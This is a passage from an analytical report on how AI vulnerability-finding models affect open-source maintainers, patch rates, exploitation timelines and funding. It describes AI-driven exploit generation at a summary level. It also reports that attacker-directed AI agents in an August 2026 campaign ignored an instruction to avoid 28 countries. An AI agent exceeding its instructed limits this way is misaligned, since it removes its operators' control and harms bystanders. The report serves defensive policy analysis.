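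Mozilla could also publish the age of each flaw and the amount of computing used to find it. If searches in late 2026 mostly found flaws in code written since April, and older flaws took more and more computing to find, the supply of old flaws would be running down. Finding many flaws in code from 2010 with little computing would suggest the opposite.

Data from attackers would be harder to get but more direct. When investigators catch someone using a zero-day, the developer could check whether its own models find that flaw in the same version. Prices from the market for exploits would also help. Ozment and Schechter suggested in 2006 that the cost of finding a flaw might measure security better than the number of reports. If the price of a working Firefox exploit rose while AI made searching cheaper, that would be good evidence that usable flaws were becoming scarce.

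## Whether flaws can be fixed as fast as AI finds them, and who does the work

By early November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. A company can run more copies of a model to search faster, but people still have to check each report, agree on a fix and release it, and many of the people who do this in open source are unpaid.

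### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026 Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates, meaning suspected flaws before anyone checks them. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic published figures for what happened to those:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 6,202 | 27% of all candidates |
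| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those found |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Real, and still high or critical after the check | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, so 175 of the 530 reported flaws went straight to them with only the model's own severity rating. The 530 are therefore not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

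Most candidate flaws were still awaiting triage. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, though Mythos Preview had overrated the severity of many. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 that deserved a high or critical rating, about 50 times as many as maintainers had patched.

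In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, while maintainers had at most 455 left to patch. Anthropic's larger backlog was partly deliberate, because several maintainers had told the company they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches.

Anthropic also attributed the low number of patches to timing, since most of the reports were still early in their 90-day period. Its count misses some patches that maintainers released without an advisory. Anthropic says maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases.

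These figures exclude the more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic hasn't given a total number of patches for the partners, so outsiders can't calculate their overall repair rate.

### The backlog by November

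Anthropic has since extended the open-source count on its dashboard to 2 November. The table compares the new figures with those it posted in May. Both columns cover flaws of every severity, so the May figures are larger than the 530 and 75 above.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
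| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Maintainers received between six and seven new reports for each new patch.

These numbers also show that timing was only a small part of the problem. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have no known patch more than five months later, long after the 90-day period had ended. Many of the unpatched reports probably described minor flaws, and some may have been duplicates.

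Many candidate flaws were also still waiting to be checked. Anthropic had counted 37,966 by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received only 1,862 reports of these confirmed flaws, partly because some were already known. Another 3,225 reports had gone to maintainers directly, without an independent check.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck judges the same record much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period. Garrity also found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and evidence that attackers had used two of those flaws.

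The German news site KIberblick checked these claims against the dashboard. Its article *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The dashboard's 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report, so it is the better measure of repair. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products at the end of its article. The low share of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the flaws were useless to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time.

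Garrity's point about duplicates is stronger, though not for the reason he gives. The list marked two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase is not a sign, as Garrity thinks, that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic had reported many of these duplicates before it noticed them. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A month later, its count of direct reports was 3,225. Some maintainers had presumably spent time working out that two long reports described the same bug.

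In May Anthropic promised to give much more detail about what it had learned, but only after users had widely installed the patches. As KIberblick points out, outsiders could still measure only the open-source part in November. The dashboard did not show any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco had found in their own code and quietly fixed.

### Why firms fix their own code faster

Within three weeks of launching Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, Anthropic said customers had used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview at this work, found them. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

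Anthropic attributes this to the companies fixing their own code. The person who finds a flaw there can talk directly to the person who wrote the code, without writing a formal report for a stranger or negotiating a publication date. A manager can also move ten engineers from a new feature to security for a month, which no one can do with volunteers.

Large software firms now release fixes in large batches. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from the Czech academic network, lists 318 flaws that Atlassian fixed across its products in November 2026 and 204 fixed in Chrome. Mosk's study found that Glasswing firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws without taking longer to fix them, which also suggests that well-staffed companies can keep up.

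Firms can also catch mistakes early, when they are easiest to fix. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) mentions three exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that its researchers reported and Google fixed within days of a programmer adding them. After a few days the programmer still remembers the change, while someone repairing a ten-year-old file may first have to work out why the code is there.

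Company figures for repairs depend on what counts as a fix. OpenAI said in June that its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, while the tool's automatic check counted more than 500,000. The smaller figure is safer to rely on, because the larger one could include code that programmers deleted or rewrote for other reasons.

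Money and a good model don't help much when a firm doesn't control the code. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, said that banks had contacted the company after AI models found flaws the banks were "not equipped to fix". *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes this as one reason for the new industry coalitions. A bank can patch its own copy of a library like Fernzip, but it then has to maintain that copy itself or persuade the maintainers to accept the change.

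### Too many reports, including good ones

Maintainers' complaints about AI changed during 2026. In January, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless AI-generated text. By spring, according to Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, maintainers were receiving large numbers of reports about real flaws. Anthropic links the change to better models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

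In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL calls the AI security reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but says Anthropic's recent ones are as good as human reports or sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit are especially useful because an engineer can confirm them immediately. But the number of messages to OpenSSL's security inbox also rose from about nine a month to about 70.

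Good reports can still waste a maintainer's time when several people send the same one. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Because the list is private, they couldn't see that someone else had already reported a flaw. The overlap makes each fix more valuable, but it also adds work for the people who read the reports.

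The curl project has published the most detail about this work. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2025), wrote that the project received three or four security reports a week. Assessing each one took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several of the seven security team members. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described receiving about ten new reports a day for several days.

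If each report took two hours, an invented and probably low figure, 3.5 reports a week would take 7 hours. Ten a day would take 140 hours a week, the work of three and a half full-time people, before anyone had written a patch.

The curl team decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, says that the key maintainers had been "brought to the brink of what we can muster". More than 90% of reports in recent years had turned out to be less than high severity. Publishing these reports lets outsiders help assess and fix the flaws, and should let researchers see what others have already reported. Stenberg accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws.

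Maintainers can't easily ignore minor reports. If curl's maintainers refuse to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the person who reported it can appeal and someone else may assign one. Stenberg has instead started to reject more reports about bizarre combinations of settings that no real program would use. Models are good at finding these, and curl has so many options that the number of combinations is nearly endless.

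Some volunteers have taken breaks from security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October, after a similar summer break at curl. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says that no emergency came up and that slightly fewer reports than usual came in. Even so, September was the foundation's busiest month yet, with 34 published CVEs, all from before the pause. Gascón says unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript world, and that the break made it possible to keep going. One quiet break doesn't show that pauses are safe, because a serious flaw could be reported during the next one.

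### Forty-five reports to curl

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for flaws and sends the results to maintainers without human review. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. Projects must ask to join and can leave. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, so maintainers can put them off.

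Outside testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. According to Anthropic, 85 met its standard for a formal report, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. Curl's experience was less impressive. It joined in late October, and on 5 November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict:

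| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The testers looked only at findings the model considered serious, while Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low and one as medium. Curl is also unusually well tested, and its team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The model was right about 41 of the 45 reports if a report only had to point to something worth changing, but about only five by a stricter standard.

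This also helps explain how Anthropic can report that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real while maintainers complain about them. The percentage measures how often a security firm agreed that a bug existed, including bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the code. It doesn't show which reports a maintainer with little free time should read first.

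Severity ratings should help people decide which flaws to fix first, but models exaggerate them. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Ratings don't help set priorities when nearly every flaw is rated urgent.

Stenberg still concludes that the reports were of high quality, though they were far too long and too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. He notes that someone else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. But he may reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

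### Patches written by AI

Models could reduce maintainers' work by writing the fix as well as the report. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in them without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and produced patches for 11.

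The contest showed that automatic repair was possible before the models of 2026 existed, but its conditions were much simpler than those of ordinary maintenance. The organisers knew where they had put the flaws and could test every patch automatically, so no volunteer maintainer had to decide whether to trust a patch.

Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, contributed 72 security fixes to real projects between April and October 2025, according to Google's figure cited by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Anthropic says that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, and that the company will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed.

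A good patch has to do more than stop one exploit. Suppose a model repairs Fernzip by making it reject every file in the format that the volunteer added in 2011. The exploit would fail and many automatic tests would pass, but hospitals could no longer open scans in that format. Another patch might add the missing check only in the place the report mentions and leave the same mistake in a neighbouring function. This failure is harder to spot, because everything works and the advisory lists the flaw as fixed.

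Some of the patches proposed in the 45 AI-generated reports on curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. The one completely wrong report was so mistaken about the situation that a maintainer who accepted its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Forty-five reports on one project are too few to estimate a general error rate.

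Human programmers write incomplete fixes too, and AI makes these more dangerous. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new CVEs, "an army of AI-using researchers" feeds the fixes to models and looks for similar mistakes or omissions. Attackers can do the same, so they can use an incomplete patch to work out where to look for remaining flaws while users believe they are protected.

Maintainers could run that search before a release to check whether a new fix covers all the places it should. For Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, the security company Trail of Bits built a system that takes a known CVE, looks for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in a project and discards likely false alarms and duplicates. An engineer then confirms the strongest results. Trail of Bits found models especially good at this kind of search.

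Better patches would still speed up only part of the work. Suppose a maintainer spends eight hours on each flaw: three understanding the report, three writing the fix, and two reviewing and releasing it. The maintainer could handle five flaws in a 40-hour week, or eight if a model wrote perfect patches in seconds. That 60% gain would help a lot, but OpenSSL's inbox grew almost eightfold and curl's reports grew about twentyfold during the worst days of October.

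Patches from outsiders also create a backlog. Stenberg reported a steep rise in code changes that people had written with AI, some of them good. He suspects that some contributors don't understand what their AI agent produced, because they answer questions with long generated explanations. Curl now limits each contributor to two unfinished changes at a time. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, also say in the article by Zorz that even if AI's contributions improve, people still have to judge the extra volume.

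A project could remove this limit by letting models approve patches as well. A company might risk that on a service it can restore in minutes, but the risk is much bigger for a library in billions of devices, where a bad release could break things its maintainers have never heard of. Even in Anthropic's commercial scanning product, a person has to approve every patch.

### What maintainers get from each programme

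AI companies mostly help maintainers by giving them reports or credits for using models. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* supports giving maintainers access to strong models, arguing that maintainers have never been under more stress. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits through its Defender Advantage Fund. Projects can use grants to patch known flaws in widely used software, automate scanning and repair in a way others can copy, or redesign software so that a whole class of attack stops working.

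TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers". Credits help a project that already has someone with time to run the model and read its output, but a sole maintainer with a day job can't use them to take time off for that work.

Money can pay for the time needed to fix flaws. Alpha-Omega, a programme of the Open Source Security Foundation, mostly gives grants that projects can spend on security staff and audits. Anthropic has partnered with it to help maintainers process and triage reports. But someone still has to find a suitable person to hire, and very few people know an old encryption library well.

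OpenAI's Patch the Planet directly provides software projects with engineers to help fix flaws. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the first phase. Each project first tells the Trail of Bits engineers where it wants help. The engineers then reproduce every finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and write a patch in the style the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide what to accept. Projects also receive AI subscriptions and credits. Curl, Python and Go were among the first to join.

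According to OpenAI, Patch the Planet had worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches by late June. These figures are too vague to calculate a repair rate. The method fits the problem better than sending more reports, because it leaves maintainers with only the decisions that they alone can make. OpenAI says that its models produce many false positives and that human review was extremely valuable. But 19 projects is far fewer than the 680 that had received Anthropic's reports by November, and a company can't keep its entire research staff on free work forever.

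KIberblick's much smaller KIberschutz project took the same approach, using AI to search 15 open-source projects and having people check every finding before reporting it. Maintainers fixed 80% of its 120 reports. That figure is also self-reported, and small batches are easier to handle, but it is still far higher than the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard.

Between May and July 2026 other companies and foundations announced at least five initiatives to speed up repair with AI:

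- IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell, with $5 billion behind it, to repair the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers run.
- Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched Athena.
- The Linux Foundation announced Akrites.
- FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial industry, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance.
- Nvidia introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance.

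Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 flaws by October and opened its clearinghouse to all customers, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). Red Hat employs engineers and knows which old versions its customers depend on, so it can give them usable fixes without waiting for volunteers, who often no longer support those versions. Everyone else benefits only if Red Hat also gives the fix to the original project and a maintainer has time to review it.

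| Programme | What it mainly gives | What the project still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scans and OSS Scanner | Reports, some with suggested patches | People to judge the reports and finish the fixes |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Model credits | People to run the models |
| Alpha-Omega | Cash | Someone suitable to hire |
| Patch the Planet | Engineers, models and credits | Time to approve changes, and help after the engineers leave |
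| Lightwell | Repaired packages for paying customers | Time to review any fixes it receives |

Having so many separate efforts could also repeat Torvalds's problem on a larger scale. Curl was already taking part in both Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner while independent researchers kept sending their own reports. If five coalitions search the same popular library, its maintainer may receive five reports of the same flaw, while nobody checks an obscure library that a thousand hospitals use.

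### Who should pay

A rough calculation suggests that fixing the flaws would cost little by the standards of the companies involved. If each of the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws takes three days of skilled work, fixing them all would take about 61 working years and cost $9 million at $150,000 a year. Dealing with all 37,966 candidates at the same rate would cost almost $80 million, less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. The three days and the salary are guesses, and new flaws would keep arriving, but large technology firms could afford the work even if it cost several times more.

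Getting the right people is harder. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. A new employee may need months before the other developers trust them to approve changes. Much of the benefit of money spent this year will therefore come next year, which is a good reason to spend it before the worst of the transition.

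*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argues that corporations should contribute money and people to open-source software, because they rely on systems that volunteers maintain in their free time. Quintin wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, after October's emergency in PHP, a language behind most websites. A Harvard Business School paper cited by the ACM authors estimates that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist.

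Each company does better if another one pays for the work. Imagine that $20,000 of work on Fernzip would save each of 1,000 banks $500. The work is worth $500,000 to the banks as a group, but any single bank that paid for it would lose $19,500, and its competitors would benefit for free. An industry fund can solve this if enough banks join and agree to share the cost, which is one argument for an alliance like the one FINOS set up. Voluntary funds also tend to favour famous projects. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million.

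Some maintainers may not want corporate money if the company then sets their priorities. A bank that pays for a full-time developer will probably expect that person to fix what the bank uses. This is less of a problem when a foundation collects the money and the project decides how to spend it.

Governments can get around the free-rider problem by funding maintenance through taxes. This also benefits small clinics and water companies that could never fund a software library themselves. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for open-source maintenance. But countries can free-ride on each other as banks do, and a model can often find another hundred flaws before a public grant arrives. Maintainers may also hesitate to give early details of flaws to a government that runs its own hacking operations, so funders shouldn't make sharing those details a condition of a grant.

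Another view is that whoever sells a product should be responsible for all the code in it, including code they got for free. The supplier of the hospital's imaging system chose Fernzip, makes money from it and knows how the system uses it. The supplier can therefore tell when a flaw doesn't matter to the hospital because it is in an unused feature. Neither the volunteer nor the model has the information to judge that. The European Union has begun to impose legal duties along these lines.

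However, vendors could meet such duties in ways that make things worse. A hundred vendors might each patch a private copy of Fernzip, duplicating work and leaving the public version vulnerable. Or they might send the volunteer a hundred urgent demands for a fix. Making vendors responsible helps maintainers only if vendors contribute finished patches or pay people to work on the original project.

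AI developers also have a responsibility, since their models produce the reports. Garrity complains that OSS Scanner moves the work of checking onto the maintainers Glasswing promised to help. In Anthropic's defence, it didn't create the flaws, and it sends unreviewed reports only to projects that ask for them. Keeping quiet about the flaws would also be dangerous when attackers have similar models. But a company that can afford to search a thousand projects can also pay people to check what it finds, and it knows best how many reports are coming next month. It would be reasonable to expect developers to budget for checking and repairs whenever they run a large search.

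## Whether fixes reach running systems before attackers do

In 2025, organisations typically took about six weeks to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already known to be using, longer than in 2024. In August 2026, a single attacker using a group of AI agents broke into a first victim four days after the exploited flaws became public. The damage from such gaps depends on how quickly operators install fixes and on what protects the machines they can't patch.

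### How fast organisations install fixes

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. Among breaches with a known entry point, 31% began with an exploit, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Verizon also studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

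The security company Qualys supplied much of the patching data. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that the study counts every instance of a CISA-listed flaw on customers' systems, then checks each week after the listing how many are still open. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% looked unlikely to close soon.

In the same data, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it is only nine days. That figure probably describes individual machines, while Verizon's 43 days describes whole organisations. A hospital that patches 90 of its 100 machines on day 9 and the last ten on day 43 would fit both figures.

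*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a longer delay, with a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws. Moody's and Verizon may have studied different kinds of organisation or started counting at different points, so the difference doesn't show that patching slowed further during 2026.

Organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than ever before, but they also had far more to close. Qualys counted 527 million instances of listed flaws, up from 69 million four years earlier, though some of the increase could come from monitoring more machines. Verizon suggests the data may show a limit on how fast patching can go if people have to approve each step. Abbasi concludes that companies need automatic repair, which Qualys sells.

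### How soon attackers use a flaw

Published figures for the time to exploit range from 80 days to less than zero. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the average for 2025 at minus seven days, or a week before the patch. The company takes this as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*). But a few long-running zero-day attacks can pull an average below zero. If attackers exploit seven flaws 16 days after the patch and three flaws 60 days before it, the average is about minus seven days, even though most of the flaws were exploited after the patch.

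*Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses VulnCheck's larger list and measures the time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes a much more dramatic figure from the Zero Day Clock project.

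| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Average time from patch to exploitation | | 7 days before the patch (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Resilient Cyber, citing the Zero Day Clock | Median time to exploit | 771 days (2018) | about 4 hours (2024) |

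Garrity's median is long partly because it includes flaws that had been public for years before anyone saw an attack. A count of quick attacks is more useful for judging whether AI has made attackers faster. Garrity found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, so attackers exploited a smaller share of them within 31 days.

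AI probably didn't cause the rise in break-ins that Verizon measured. Verizon's researchers mostly blamed patching backlogs, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher also says AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025. But all this data ends by June 2026, before anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

Publishing a patch can also draw more attackers to a flaw that others are already exploiting. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that at least four groups had probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Google's analysts saw six more groups exploit it afterwards. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint before the July patch, and three more did so afterwards. The publicity may have attracted some of the later groups, whether or not they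 studied the patch.

### From a published fix to an attack

An attacker who wants to use an N-day has to notice the fix, work out what it repaired, write an exploit and find machines that still have the flaw. AI makes each step less work, so attackers can also try flaws in less common products.

In Anthropic's tests, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The exploits gave full control of a machine to someone who already had limited access, so an attacker would first need to get that access by other means.

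By November, Google had found an attacker's system that turned security updates into exploits with no person involved at any stage, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found the system on an attacker's server exposed to the internet. It watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Finding the system on one server shows that attackers have built such tools, but not how many attackers use them.

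The August case better shows the possible damage. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at a product that manages office printers. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

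The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so no AI company could have cut off access. The agents also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. Attackers who want to spare hospitals or avoid provoking a particular government may not be able to rely on such agents.

### An example of faster attacks and faster patching

In an invented example, operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. Half are still vulnerable after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90. A machine counts as exposed from the day attackers have an exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. If *H* is the number of days it takes to patch half the remaining machines, and the exploit arrives *E* days after the patch, the average exposure per machine is

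average exposure = (*H* ÷ 0.693) × 0.5^(*E*/*H*)

The part in brackets is the average wait for a patch. With a half-life of 30 days, the average is 43 days, which is longer than the half-life because a few machines go unpatched for a very long time. The rest of the formula is the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit arrives, which is 72% if it arrives on day 14 and 98% if it arrives on day 1. The table also includes a zero-day that attackers start using a week before the patch is released. This adds seven days to every machine's wait.

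| When attackers have an exploit | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 15 days | Half patched every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days after the patch | 31 days | 11 days | 3 days |
| 1 day after the patch | 42 days | 21 days | 9 days |
| 7 days before the patch | 50 days | 29 days | 17 days |

If AI brings the exploit forward from day 14 to day 1, average exposure rises from 31 days to 42. Patching twice as fast then cuts it to 21 days, less than before AI. Faster patching can therefore more than offset faster exploits, at least on machines operators eventually patch.

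Machines that nobody patches add a lot to average exposure. Suppose that 9% of machines, the share Qualys found still unpatched, stay vulnerable for the whole year, while operators patch the rest at the 30-day rate. If an exploit is available on day 1, average exposure over the first year is 71 days. Patching the other machines twice as fast lowers this to 52 days. Finding two thirds of the forgotten machines and patching them at the ordinary rate has the same effect. For an organisation like Equifax, a complete list of its computers could reduce exposure as much as a far faster patching team would.

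### Choosing what to patch first

No organisation can install every patch immediately, so it has to choose. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and allowed them to postpone others. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

- Can people reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
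- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it gets the worst answer to all four questions. They had until 7 December 2026 to adopt this timetable. The law firm Wiley Rein calls CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch.

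Even a three-day deadline can be too slow, because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Rapid7 found a median of five days between a flaw's publication and its listing, so a three-day deadline would typically end on day 8. The attacker in the August case was breaking into organisations by day 5. AI agents should also make more flaws meet the automation test, so more patches will become urgent at once.

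Some organisations patch vulnerabilities that are likely to be exploited before CISA lists them. Abbasi reports that Qualys customers fixed 64 million instances this way in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of vulnerable instances grew faster, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Operators can also check whether their systems use the vulnerable code. Resilient Cyber cites research by the security company Endor Labs, which found that applications couldn't reach 92% of the critical open-source flaws that ordinary scanners reported. Postponing fixes for unused code still carries some risk. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) noted that two of the flaws CISA added to its list in August 2026 were 11 years old.

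### Machines that can't be stopped

A water company may be able to stop a pump controller only during annual maintenance. A patch released at a random point in the year will then wait six months on average. If attackers have an exploit 14 days after the patch is released, the controller is exposed for an average of 169 days, compared with 182 if they have one after a day. Faster exploits therefore make only a small difference here. The larger danger is that AI could make it easy to attack controllers that few people previously had the skill or patience to study.

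Medical devices have a similar problem. A faulty update to an infusion pump could hurt a patient, so the manufacturer has to test each change carefully, and the hospital often can't change the software on its own. The machine may also stay in use long after support for its original operating system ends. Replacing a working scanner only because its software is old could cost a hospital more than all its other security work that year.

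These machines are often safer than their software suggests, because an attacker has to cross other networks to reach them. In its first test on AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, Mythos Preview got no further than the ordinary office computers, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* (2026), though a later version got through.

### Fixes that never arrive

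Some products have no one left to repair them. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, said in CyberScoop that AI tools do well in places defenders stopped looking years ago, such as forgotten firmware (the software built into devices) and routers whose makers went out of business. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a router has no maker to report it to. Its owner can only replace it or keep attackers away from it, and many owners don't know the maker is gone.

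In other cases a fix exists but never reaches the version people use. Open-source projects usually develop new code on a main branch and maintain older releases separately. When maintainers fix a flaw in the main branch, someone also has to copy the fix into each supported release (called backporting). Suppose Fernzip's maintainers fix the code that will become version 5 but forget version 4, which the hospital runs. The hospital could install every update on the day it came out and still be vulnerable.

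Roi Nisimi of Orca Security, a cloud security company, searched for security fixes that were never copied to older releases and says the search returned thousands of results. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the public record of the change often named the security advisory. But only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and small projects tend to neglect the tools that would copy fixes automatically. Attackers can search the same public records for missing fixes.

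This kind of search could help defenders more than most searches do, because the fix already exists and a maintainer mainly has to adapt it to older code and test it. Red Hat's Lightwell does some of this work for its customers. A project could also check for missing backports before publishing an advisory, which would take little effort and remove an easy target.

### Replacing old cryptography

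Cryptography protects passwords, payments and medical records as they travel between machines, and proves that a software update came from its real maker. In early December 2026, US officials urged organisations to replace ageing cryptography faster. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had prompted the call, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

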